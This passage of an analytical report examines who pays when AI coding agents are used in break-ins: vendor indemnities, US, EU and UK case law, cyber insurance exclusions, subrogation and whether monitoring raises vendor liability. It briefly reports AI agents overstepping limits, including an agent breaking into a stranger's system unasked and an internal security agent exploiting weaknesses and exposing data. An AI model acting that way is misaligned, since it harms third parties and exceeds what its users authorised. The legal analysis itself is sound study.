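If the thief instead steals a subscription to the deployer's product, the deployer would probably still owe the vendor $4.0m, because the claim arises from its application. It could recover from the subscriber only under its own terms. If those terms used Anthropic's consumer wording, which covers a user's "alleged use" as well as actual use, the deployer would have an argument against a subscriber who had only lost a password.

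| How the vendor's $4.0m divides | Vendor | Deployer | Account holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's own subscription, deployer can pay | None | $4.0m | None |
| Intruder's own subscription, deployer has $1.5m | $2.5m | $1.5m | None |
| Intruder subscribes directly to the vendor | $4.0m | No deployer | None |
| Stolen vendor key, indemnity covers the thief's use | $3.7m | No deployer | $0.3m |
| Stolen vendor key, only the capped claim succeeds | $3.98m | No deployer | $0.02m |

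The intruder appears in the table only as an account holder who pays nothing. In the last two rows, the account holder is instead the developer who lost the key.

### Users whose agents act unasked

Contract terms are hardest on users who asked for something harmless. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf and require them to accept that these may not operate as intended. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make users responsible for what its agentic features do, and for giving those features suitable limits and oversight.

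In the earlier version of the $4.0m loss, where the agent acted unasked, the jury assigned $2.5m to the vendor and $1.0m to the deployer. The vendor's indemnity would move its $2.5m to the deployer. If the deployer had copied Anthropic's consumer terms, it could then seek the combined $3.5m from the user. A user like Andrew, who wanted a place in a gym class, would owe that amount even though the jury had found the user blameless.

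Vendors seem unlikely to pursue an ordinary user for such an amount, because the publicity would be terrible and the user couldn't pay. US courts can also refuse to enforce a term so one-sided that it is unconscionable. But a company that uses agents in its business can pay, and it is much less likely to persuade a court that the terms are unconscionable.

### Limits that courts place on these terms

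A deployer's best argument against paying is a court finding that the vendor was careless. California law governs both vendors' business terms for US customers. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the state's supreme court explained that a company seeking indemnity for its own active negligence must use particularly clear language, which courts read strictly against it. Neither vendor's indemnity mentions the vendor's negligence. Anthropic uses the word in its liability cap, so a deployer could argue that Anthropic deliberately left it out of the indemnity.

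In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the same court described passive negligence as mere failure to act, such as not discovering a danger. Negligence is active when the company took part in the careless act, or knew of it and let it continue. A vendor might therefore keep its indemnity if it never noticed the intruder's account, but might lose it if it received alerts about the account and left it open. It would then share the judgment with the deployer. A weak filter that the vendor itself designed is harder to classify, though designing one looks more like an act than an omission.

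In *Crawford*, a window maker that had promised to defend a property developer had to pay part of the developer's legal costs, although a jury found that the window maker had not been negligent. A deployer may likewise have to fund the vendor's defence long before anyone decides whether the deployer owes the judgment. The vendors' terms also give the deployer control of that defence, which creates a conflict of interest, because the deployer escapes the indemnity if the trial shows that the vendor was actively careless.

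California law also limits the caps. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release that would have protected a city from a claim of gross negligence over a child's drowning. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. A deployer that had paid the manufacturer could use these cases to get past the $1.2m cap, but only by proving conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. OpenAI's agreement already lifts the cap for gross negligence, but Anthropic's doesn't.

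The public may never learn whether these arguments succeed, because both vendors send disputes with business customers to private arbitration before a single arbitrator. Arbitrators needn't publish their decisions or follow each other's, and courts rarely overturn them. A deployer might therefore not know whether a vendor had already won or lost the same point against others.

An indemnity is also worth only what the deployer can pay. The vendor still owes the manufacturer $4.0m if the deployer goes bankrupt. Neither vendor's published business terms require a deployer to buy insurance or set money aside.

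### Consumers and small businesses in Europe

EU Directive 93/13 makes a standard term unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses nearly the same test. An uncapped promise by a $20-a-month subscriber to cover a vendor's legal bills would be hard to defend under either law.

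OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, don't require consumers to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss, and consumers can sue in their local courts. If the customer uses the service for business, however, OpenAI's liability is capped, California law applies, and a business or organisation has to cover OpenAI for claims by outsiders. A freelance programmer in Lyon who uses one account for hobbies and paid work could fall under either set of rules, depending on which the programmer was doing when the agent broke into a stranger's system.

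Larger business customers get less protection. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts strike down unreasonable limits on liability in a company's standard terms, even when the customer is a business. But Irish law governs the business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI use for UK customers, so the Act may not apply. English courts also tend to want clear wording before they let a party pass on the cost of its own negligence, following *Canada Steamship v The King* (1952).

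### What would change who pays

The simplest change would be to limit the deployer's indemnity. If the parties capped it at a year's fees, like their other obligations, the deployer in the example would owe $1.2m and the vendor would bear $2.8m. Excluding the vendor's own negligence from the indemnity would move more of the loss to the vendor, which would then bear the share a jury assigned to it.

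Large customers can get a vendor's standard terms changed. The services agreement that OpenAI uses for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, omits the customer's indemnity. Federal agencies have a special reason to insist on this, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids them from making open-ended promises to pay. A deployer that spends tens of millions of dollars a year might negotiate a cap on its indemnity, but a startup that accepts the terms by ticking a box has much less bargaining power.

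A published ruling that a general indemnity doesn't cover a vendor's negligent safeguards would change the outcome for thousands of deployers. A court could issue one if a vendor and a deployer had negotiated a contract without an arbitration clause. Vendors could respond by rewriting the indemnity in their standard terms to cover their own negligence expressly, since both companies can update those terms on about 30 days' notice.

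Vendors would find it harder to use contracts to avoid liability under a new statute. If Congress passed the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, a developer without reasonable safeguards could be breaking federal law when its agent hacked someone. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, so the deployer would no longer have to cover such a claim. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity has no such exception, but its customers could argue that section 1668 voids it where OpenAI itself broke the law. In the example, the vendor would then have to pay the manufacturer's $4.0m itself, minus any share it could still recover from the deployer for the deployer's own carelessness.

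## What cyber insurance pays, excludes and recovers from others

The manufacturer can get its first payment without winning a lawsuit, because its own insurer owes payment under the cyber policy regardless of who was at fault. That claim should take months, not years. The amount also matters to the vendor, because an insurer that has paid $3.0m has a reason to sue whoever supplied the tool, but one that has paid very little does not.

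### What an ordinary policy pays for

Each insurer writes its own cyber policy, but most are similar. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists ransom payments, business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigations and legal costs among the usual items, and notes that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a claim. It is also the largest part of the manufacturer's claim, at $2.0m of the $4.0m.

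Unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems normally triggers cyber cover, as do certain other events, and the intruder's choice of tools seldom matters. QBE, a large insurer, told Reuters that it treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". *The End of 'Silent AI'*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks and says some insurers have added clauses confirming that they cover AI-driven attacks. Insurers should therefore pay the same for an ordinary break-in whether or not an AI assistant helped the intruder.

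Whether insurance covers the manufacturer's lost profit depends more on what the intruder did than on how he did it. Business interruption cover usually applies only if the policyholder's systems stop working, and only after a waiting period of several hours. If the intruder copied files while the factory kept running, the manufacturer may need separate cover for reputational damage to recover sales lost because customers were frightened away. If he attacked a supplier's system, as may have happened to Cummins, the manufacturer needs cover for interruptions at its suppliers, which often has a lower limit.

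### Who counts as an attacker

Some policies describe the attacker as well as the event, and may refer to access by an unauthorised person or to a malicious act. When a human intruder directs an agent, a court should readily find that either phrase applies, because a person gave the orders and meant harm.

An agent that breaks in without being asked fits these phrases less well. The hacked firm never gave it permission, so its access was unauthorised, but it isn't a person and its user may only have wanted to book a gym class. If Hugging Face had a policy that covered only malicious acts, its insurer could point out that the company's own chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A policy that refers only to unauthorised access avoids this problem. According to Claims Journal, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording in August 2026, partly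 because they weren't sure whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

### State-backed attacks

Almost every cyber policy excludes war. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which the US government attributed to Russia's military, spread around the world and cost the drug maker Merck about $1.4bn. Some of Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion concerned military action and Merck was a civilian company far from any fighting.

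Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that "significantly impair the ability of a state to function" or its security capabilities. An attack on one manufacturer would fall far short of that threshold. But insurers can exclude more, and the strictest model clause published by Lloyd's trade association excludes losses from any cyber operation by a state.

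The companies that the Chinese state-sponsored group broke into with Claude Code could have lost their cover under the strictest clause, but would probably have kept it under the mildest, since nobody reported damage to essential services. An insurer must also show that a state was behind the attack. If no government has attributed the attack, some of the model clauses let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference. Anthropic isn't a government, but an insurer would cite its public statement that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A vendor that identifies the hackers may therefore make it harder for their victims to collect on their insurance.

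### Many victims at once

Insurers can pay for a hundred unrelated break-ins a year because they spread the cost over many policyholders and price it into premiums. They worry more about a single cause that hits thousands of policyholders in the same week. Chubb and some other insurers therefore cover "widespread events" on separate terms, with a lower limit, a higher retention or a share of the loss that the policyholder must pay.

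These clauses were mainly meant for flaws in popular software and failures at large cloud providers. It is less clear how they apply to a campaign like the one Fagerland uncovered, in which one hacker's agents broke into over 100 organisations. If the agents used the same flaw everywhere, an insurer can fairly argue that the campaign was a single widespread event. If they found a different weakness at each site, the break-ins had only the hacker and his tools in common, so they are more like separate events.

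An executive at Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. An exclusion for the failure of a widely used model would affect the firms that depend on it, but one for every loss to which the model contributed might also apply to the manufacturer's loss, because its attacker used the same assistant as thousands of other people.

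### Promises about security

Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, and a firm that answers wrongly can lose its cover. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy, alleging that the company had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed, so the insurer paid nothing.

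Other terms reduce the payment instead of removing it. Chubb has offered a clause that gives policyholders 45 days to fix a published software flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any loss that comes through it. The agents in Fagerland's case usually got in within a day, so a firm could easily be hacked well within the 45 days and still be fully covered. The UPS chief executive called even a seven-day period far too long. Insurers may shorten these periods as attacks speed up, and small firms would probably have the most trouble keeping pace.

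### A firm attacked with AI and a firm whose own AI went wrong

Most of the news about insurers and AI concerns policyholders that use AI themselves. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional hacker, and the company gave the agent its access, so the event that triggers coverage may not have occurred. Zhu (2026) argues more generally in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that losses from agents don't fit neatly into cyber, professional liability, product liability or directors' cover.

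Several of the new exclusions don't clearly distinguish between a company's own use of AI and somebody else's use of AI against it, which is what happened to the manufacturer.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that insurers can adopt. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for liability policies, which pay when the policyholder injures someone or damages their property. The forms also use the term "personal and advertising injury", which means wrongs such as libel and invasion of privacy. The table compares the three forms with an exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley and a clause in which the cyber insurer Coalition grants cover.

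| Form | Policy it changes | Wording or effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Removes only personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI |
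| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Removes claims over "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity" |
| Coalition, March 2024 | Cyber | Adds an "AI security event", in which AI "caused a failure of computer systems' security" |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code, so a coding agent qualifies.

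The three ISO forms don't affect the manufacturer's $4.0m, because they change liability policies and the manufacturer is claiming on a cyber policy. General liability policies mostly exclude data breaches already. The forms would matter if, for example, the intruder had disabled a safety control on the production line and a visitor had lost a hand. The visitor would sue the manufacturer, and its general liability insurer might refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI.

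The exclusion in CG 40 47 isn't limited to the policyholder's own AI, and US courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly. But courts also read exclusions narrowly and resolve real doubts in the policyholder's favour. The manufacturer could argue that the injury arose out of a crime, not out of the software the intruder used. This argument is good when the intruder used the assistant for a few lines of code, but weaker when the agent found the safety control and switched it off.

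Berkley's words "by any person or entity" are harder to avoid, since an intruder is a person and the wording can therefore cover an intruder's use of AI. If a shareholder sued the manufacturer's directors over weak security after the break-in, an insurer using this form could argue that the claim concerned somebody's use of AI. The insurer might not win, because the suit would be about the directors' own carelessness. Fenwick describes this as a recurring issue in coverage disputes and says cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology involved.

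Coalition's clause, by contrast, makes clear that a security failure caused by AI counts as an insured event under its cyber policies. The clause also covers fraudulent payment instructions that criminals send using deepfakes.

### What RAND found in the filings

The best evidence on how many insurers have taken a position on AI losses comes from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published on 16 September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they read the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators through the electronic system SERFF, and compared them with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws.

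They sorted insurers into three groups:

- Some exclude AI losses, through the ISO forms or broader ones of their own. Berkley's form extends to a company's statements about its AI, the training of its employees and its compliance with AI regulation.
- Others expressly cover some AI losses. Munich Re insures companies that develop or deploy AI against poor performance, hallucination, bias, privacy and copyright claims and harmful content. AXA XL covers poisoned training data, among other things. Coalition is also in this group, as are specialist newcomers such as Armilla and AIUC.
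- Most have said nothing, so whether they pay depends on wording that predates the problem.

Romanosky and Robinson think the silence on AI keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. Silence usually helps a firm attacked with AI, though, because its cyber policy refers to unauthorised access, which has occurred, and the insurer has no exclusion to rely on. Silence is most dangerous for a deployer, whose policy may not have been written with the possibility in mind that someone would claim the deployer's product helped a stranger commit a crime.

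The study identified the excluding insurers directly from the filings but inferred the silent group by elimination, and one insurer can fall into different groups for different kinds of policy. The filings come from the admitted market, where insurers submit their policy forms to state regulators. Much US cyber insurance comes from surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file them, so the study is probably a better guide to general liability than to cyber policies.

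It also has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an insurance lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers file to use them. According to RAND, ISO's standard forms of all kinds appear in more than 80 per cent of US property and casualty policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Neither figure is the share of policies that exclude AI.

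Intrusions are a small part of the incidents and lawsuits in the study. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. These counts probably understate hacking, because they include only what people noticed and reported, and victims often can't tell that an intruder used AI. Because there are few such cases, insurers have few paid claims for pricing the risk that a model vendor will have to pay for a break-in.

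### Are insurers leaving or staying?

Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are excluding AI from their policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so a shortage of priced cover creates demand for what it sells. Claims Journal, however, found that cyber insurers are mostly explaining how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions.

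Both can be right because they describe different policies. The exclusions are mostly in general liability, professional liability and directors' cover, while cyber insurers want to keep selling protection against hackers because that is their business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) names Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia Insurance and Berkley among the companies that have filed their own exclusions. It calls exclusions a healthy correction of mispriced risk, but raises the concern that insurers who leave the market will learn nothing about the losses. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, thinks a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

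Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers will gradually develop policies that cover it expressly, as they did for cyber risk. Firms can now buy cover against hacking almost anywhere, but a gradual change may come too late for a deployer with a claim to pay this year.

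### The bill for a stolen key

The owner of a stolen API key has a different kind of loss, the vendor's bill for the thief's usage. Cyber policies that pay this bill usually do so through coverage for fraudulent use of paid services, which insurers first designed for hijacked phone lines and stolen cloud computing. This coverage tends to have a sublimit, and some insurers now cap AI charges specifically.

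At Sysdig's estimate of $46,000 a day, a thief would use up a $100,000 sublimit early on the third day. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. If a thief spent at Sysdig's rate for 21 days, the bill would be $966,000, and the owner would have to pay $866,000 plus any retention. Most thefts would cost far less, and a spending limit on the owner's account with the vendor would help the owner more than a better insurance policy.

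Some owners may not even get the $100,000. A policy may require the theft to involve the policyholder's own systems, and in several of the ShinyHunters cases the thieves took the keys from a software supplier.

The key owner's third-party cover is also uncertain. It often pays when a policyholder's weak security lets a criminal use its computers to attack somebody else, but an attack made with a stolen key runs on the vendor's computers. Many policies count rented outside services as part of a firm's own systems, though an insurer could dispute whether that includes a model the owner reaches only through a key. The web developer whose copy of Claude Code the amateur took probably owes the hacked companies nothing, and so would need this cover mainly for legal fees.

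### The manufacturer's claim in figures

The manufacturer's policy has a $3m limit and a $0.25m retention. The clauses described above produce very different results on the same $4.0m loss:

| Terms that apply | Insurer pays | Manufacturer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| Policyholder bears half the loss above the retention | $1.875m | $2.125m |
| AI sublimit of 10 per cent of the policy limit | $0.3m | $3.7m |
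| State-backed exclusion, or policy cancelled for a wrong answer | Nothing | $4.0m |

A clause on widespread events or neglected software could produce the second row. The manufacturer probably knew about those risks, or at least could have found out before the attack. An AI sublimit is harsher because it might depend on the intruder's choice of tool. If he had used an older hacking program to get in by the same route and do the same damage, the insurer would have paid $2.7m more.

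The insurer would also have to prove that the sublimit applied. The Aurora group's unsecured server and the amateur's logs showed which model each had used, but most victims will find only traces that a skilled person could also have left. A sublimit for attacks that use AI would therefore encourage insurers to investigate the intruder's tools and discourage policyholders from doing so. Few cyber insurers seem to want that dispute with their customers, which may be why most AI wording in cyber policies concerns the policyholder's own systems.

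### The deployer's cover

A deployer usually relies on technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which pays when a company's carelessness in providing its product or service costs somebody else money. If the manufacturer sued the company that sold the coding product to the intruder, that company would claim under this policy. Fenwick reports that some insurers are declining to cover liability for AI outputs in these policies or excluding AI errors and decisions. If Berkley's form were attached to the policy, the deployer would almost certainly have no cover, because its whole product is a use of AI.

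Even a policy with no AI exclusion might not cover the deployer's indemnity to the vendor. Many E&O policies exclude liability that a company takes on by contract, unless it would have been liable anyway. In the earlier example, the insurer could pay the deployer's own share of the $4.0m judgment, about $1.14m, and refuse the $2.86m that the deployer owes only because of the indemnity.

Some insurers will cover a contractual indemnity if the policyholder asks for it, but a startup may not realise that it needs to ask.

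Policies that expressly cover AI don't clearly fill this gap. Munich Re covers risks from how well the AI does its job and what it says, but a coding assistant that helps an intruder may have done exactly what the user wanted. A deployer would need a clause that covers claims by strangers over what its customers did with the product.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the best view of a model vendor's own position. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One of the risks is that the company would suffer if its "guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent" misuse.

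Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and a $1.5bn copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered insuring themselves with investors' money.

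Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong as a risk factor, to protect the company against later claims that it misled its shareholders. The warning about insurers is therefore weak evidence that any of them has refused to cover Anthropic. The settlement is stronger evidence, because it was an actual cost that insurance did not fully cover.

The warning also has little to do with a $4.0m break-in. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, so it takes in $4.0m in little more than an hour. An intrusion would matter to Anthropic's finances only if a court's reasoning applied to hundreds of others, or if one agent harmed a great many people at once. A small vendor or deployer might have to close over a single uninsured claim.

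The prospectus deals separately with agents that act on their own. Reuters saw a version of it in September and reported in *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) that customers and users might sue over what such agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic told investors its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims, and that it is legally unsettled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else. The manufacturer is in a better position than the customers because it never agreed to a cap.

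### Insurers that have sued technology companies

No insurer appears to have used its right of subrogation to sue a model vendor over an intrusion by early December 2026. Insurers have sued other technology companies after breaches, though:

- In 2015 Travelers sued Ignition Studio, a web design firm. Travelers had paid about $154,000 to Alpine Bank after hackers got in through the website the firm had designed, and it blamed the firm's poor security.
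- After a ransomware attack in 2020 on Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, Travelers and Philadelphia Indemnity sued the company in Delaware to recover what they had paid its customers. In 2024 a judge dismissed their first complaints, partly because they had grouped many customers together without showing how Blackbaud's failings had caused each one's costs.
- ACE American, part of Chubb, sued two technology companies, Congruity 360 and Trustwave, after paying $500,000 to a staffing company, CoWorx, over a breach. It alleged that they had failed in their work on CoWorx's systems.

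In all three disputes the defendant was working for the hacked firm or had sold it a product. Its contract with the firm, or the work it did for it, gave the insurer a starting point. The manufacturer's insurer would have no such starting point against the company whose model the intruder used. (If the manufacturer also happened to be the vendor's customer, its contract might contain a waiver of these claims.)

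### What the insurer would have to prove

In a negligence case, the insurer would have to prove duty, breach and factual cause, just as the manufacturer would. It would also have to overcome the economic loss rule, because lost profit is still not property damage after the insurer has paid the manufacturer for it.

The insurer would also have to show that it paid a loss the policy covered. In many states, an insurer that pays an uncovered loss to keep a good customer is considered a volunteer and has no right to recover the money.

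The insurer has better evidence than most claimants. It has the forensic report on the break-in, and perhaps reports from other policyholders attacked by the same intruder. If eight of them found the same agent in their systems over six weeks, the insurer could argue that the vendor or deployer had enough time to notice. The Blackbaud ruling suggests that the insurer would still have to show separately that this carelessness caused each firm's loss, probably using the vendor's logs.

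### Who gets the money, and whether suing pays

A successful suit may not recover the whole loss, and the insurer and the manufacturer must then share the money recovered. The insurer has paid $3.0m and the manufacturer has lost $1.0m. Under the jury's earlier division of blame, the recovery is $1.4m if each defendant pays only its own share, and $3.8m if the vendor must also pay the others' shares.

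| Rule for sharing | Of $1.4m, insurer gets | Of $1.4m, manufacturer gets | Of $3.8m, insurer gets | Of $3.8m, manufacturer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer first | $0.4m | $1.0m | $2.8m | $1.0m |
| In proportion to each one's loss | $1.05m | $0.35m | $2.85m | $0.95m |
| English order | $0.65m | $0.75m | $3.0m | $0.8m |
| Insurer first | $1.4m | Nothing | $3.0m | $0.8m |

In many US states, the insurer by default gets nothing until the policyholder has recovered its whole loss, though these states often let the policy change that rule. The English order of repayment comes from *Lord Napier and Ettrick v Hunter* (1993), in which the House of Lords treated an insured loss as layers. Money recovered from others first repays the part of the loss above the policy limit ($0.75m here), then the insurer, then the policyholder's retention.

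These rules help to explain why insurers have not sued model vendors. Suppose a suit would cost the insurer $0.5m and has a 30 per cent chance of success. With proportional sharing, and each defendant paying only its own share, the insurer can expect to recover 30 per cent of $1.05m, or $315,000, so it would lose money by suing. If the vendor could have to pay the full $3.8m, the insurer can expect $855,000 and the suit is worth bringing. Even if each defendant paid only its own share, a suit would be worth bringing if ten policyholders had suffered the same loss in one campaign and the combined suit cost $1m, since the insurer could then expect $3.15m. A large insurer that has paid many victims of the same careless vendor therefore seems the most likely to sue first.

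An AI sublimit would remove most of the insurer's incentive to sue. An insurer that had paid the manufacturer only $0.3m could recover at most $0.3m, less than the $0.5m cost of the suit. The manufacturer would hold the rest of the claim, worth up to $3.7m, but would have to pay the lawyers itself just after losing nearly all of the $4.0m.

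## Does watching for misuse raise the vendor's exposure?

If a hacked firm or its insurer sues a model vendor over the intrusion, it will want the vendor's records of the intruder's account. If the vendor monitors its service, those records may show that a filter flagged the account days before the break-in. The vendor will present the flag as evidence of care, while the claimant will argue that the vendor knew and did nothing. A vendor that never monitored has no such flag in its records, so not monitoring might look safer.

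### Helping a wrongdoer knowingly

Knowledge matters most in a claim for aiding and abetting, which makes a person who knowingly helps a wrongdoer liable for the wrong itself. This claim would suit the manufacturer better than negligence because the manufacturer would not need to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, and the economic loss rule seldom blocks claims over deliberate wrongs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not mention civil liability for aiding and abetting, and the US Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that courts should not assume such liability where a statute does not provide for it. The manufacturer would therefore have to rely on state law, but state judges are likely to consult two recent Supreme Court rulings.

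In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their services, and had removed too little of its material. The Court took its test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar's partner, who kept the books for his stolen goods, was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. The claimant must prove that:

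1. the person who received the help committed a wrong that caused the injury;
2. the defendant was generally aware, when it helped, of its role in an illegal activity;
3. the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

For the third element, courts weigh how much help the defendant gave and for how long, its relationship with the wrongdoer and its state of mind. A lot of help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and strong evidence of knowledge can make up for less help. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same service as everybody else, their algorithms treated its posts like any others, and nothing tied their help to the nightclub attack. The relatives mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, and the Court knew of no duty to cut off customers after discovering misuse. It did not rule out such a duty in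 some cases, or liability for supplying especially dangerous goods.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) was also unanimous. Mexico alleged that American gun makers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The Court found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted. It also noted that the makers mostly sold through independent distributors. A company that merely knows some customers will misuse its products is not an accomplice, even if it could do more to stop them. Both opinions contrasted their facts with those of *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company kept sending one small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed.

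### What a flag proves

These rulings protect a vendor that knows only that some of its customers are hackers. A flag identifies one account, and if the intruder is using an agent, the log may also contain the address of the network under attack. The model helps directly with the break-in by writing and running the code, and the vendor gives further help with every request it answers after the flag. But the vendor still doesn't want the break-in to succeed, and a court might treat its failure to close the account as the kind of inaction the Court excused in *Taamneh*.

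A flag is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 accounts in a week and 50 of them belong to intruders. An employee who has seen only the flag knows of a one-in-twenty chance of a crime. An employee who has opened the log and watched the agent copy a stranger's customer database knows a great deal more. (What the model "noticed" probably doesn't count, since courts have so far treated assistants as tools.)

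The second employee would matter under California law. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a state appeals court said that ordinary banking services can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knew it was helping a customer commit a specific wrong. By that reasoning, an ordinary subscription could also be substantial assistance if the vendor's staff understood what they had read.

### The suits over dangerous users

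As of early December 2026, no hacked firm appears to have sued a vendor over an account the vendor had flagged. The closest cases concern stalking and shootings, where the economic loss rule isn't an obstacle.

| Suit | Alleged warning | Legal theory | Ruling so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe* (state court, San Francisco) | Ban for dangerous activity, lifted a day later; victim's own report | Negligent entrustment, negligence, product liability, unfair competition | Account locked until a hearing in May; none reported on liability |
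| Florida (state court) | General knowledge that ChatGPT was dangerous | Deceptive trade practices, public nuisance | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge suits (federal court, San Francisco) | Ban seven months before the attack; staff advice to tell police | Mainly negligence, aiding and abetting | Most chat excerpts unsealed; none reported on duty |
| Florida State University suits (federal court, Florida) | The gunman's conversations with ChatGPT | Product liability, failure to warn | None reported |

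*Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Edelson PC filed in *Doe* on 9 April for an anonymous plaintiff, alleges that OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it told him that the deactivation had been a mistake. In November she reported that he was using ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her and send them to her family and colleagues. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Much of this account comes from emails he copied to her, so OpenAI's records could change it.

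Her first claim is negligent entrustment. The ban, even though OpenAI lifted it, gives her evidence that the company knew or should have known that he was unfit to have access.

A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the November report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raised the concern that the account holder was not a party to the case and so could not defend his right to free speech. A vendor that bans a user on its own initiative needs no court order and mostly avoids this problem.

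Florida's case depends much less on any one account. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and says that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted". But the state is suing over deceptive practices and public nuisance, so it can win without meeting the aiding-and-abetting test in *Taamneh*.

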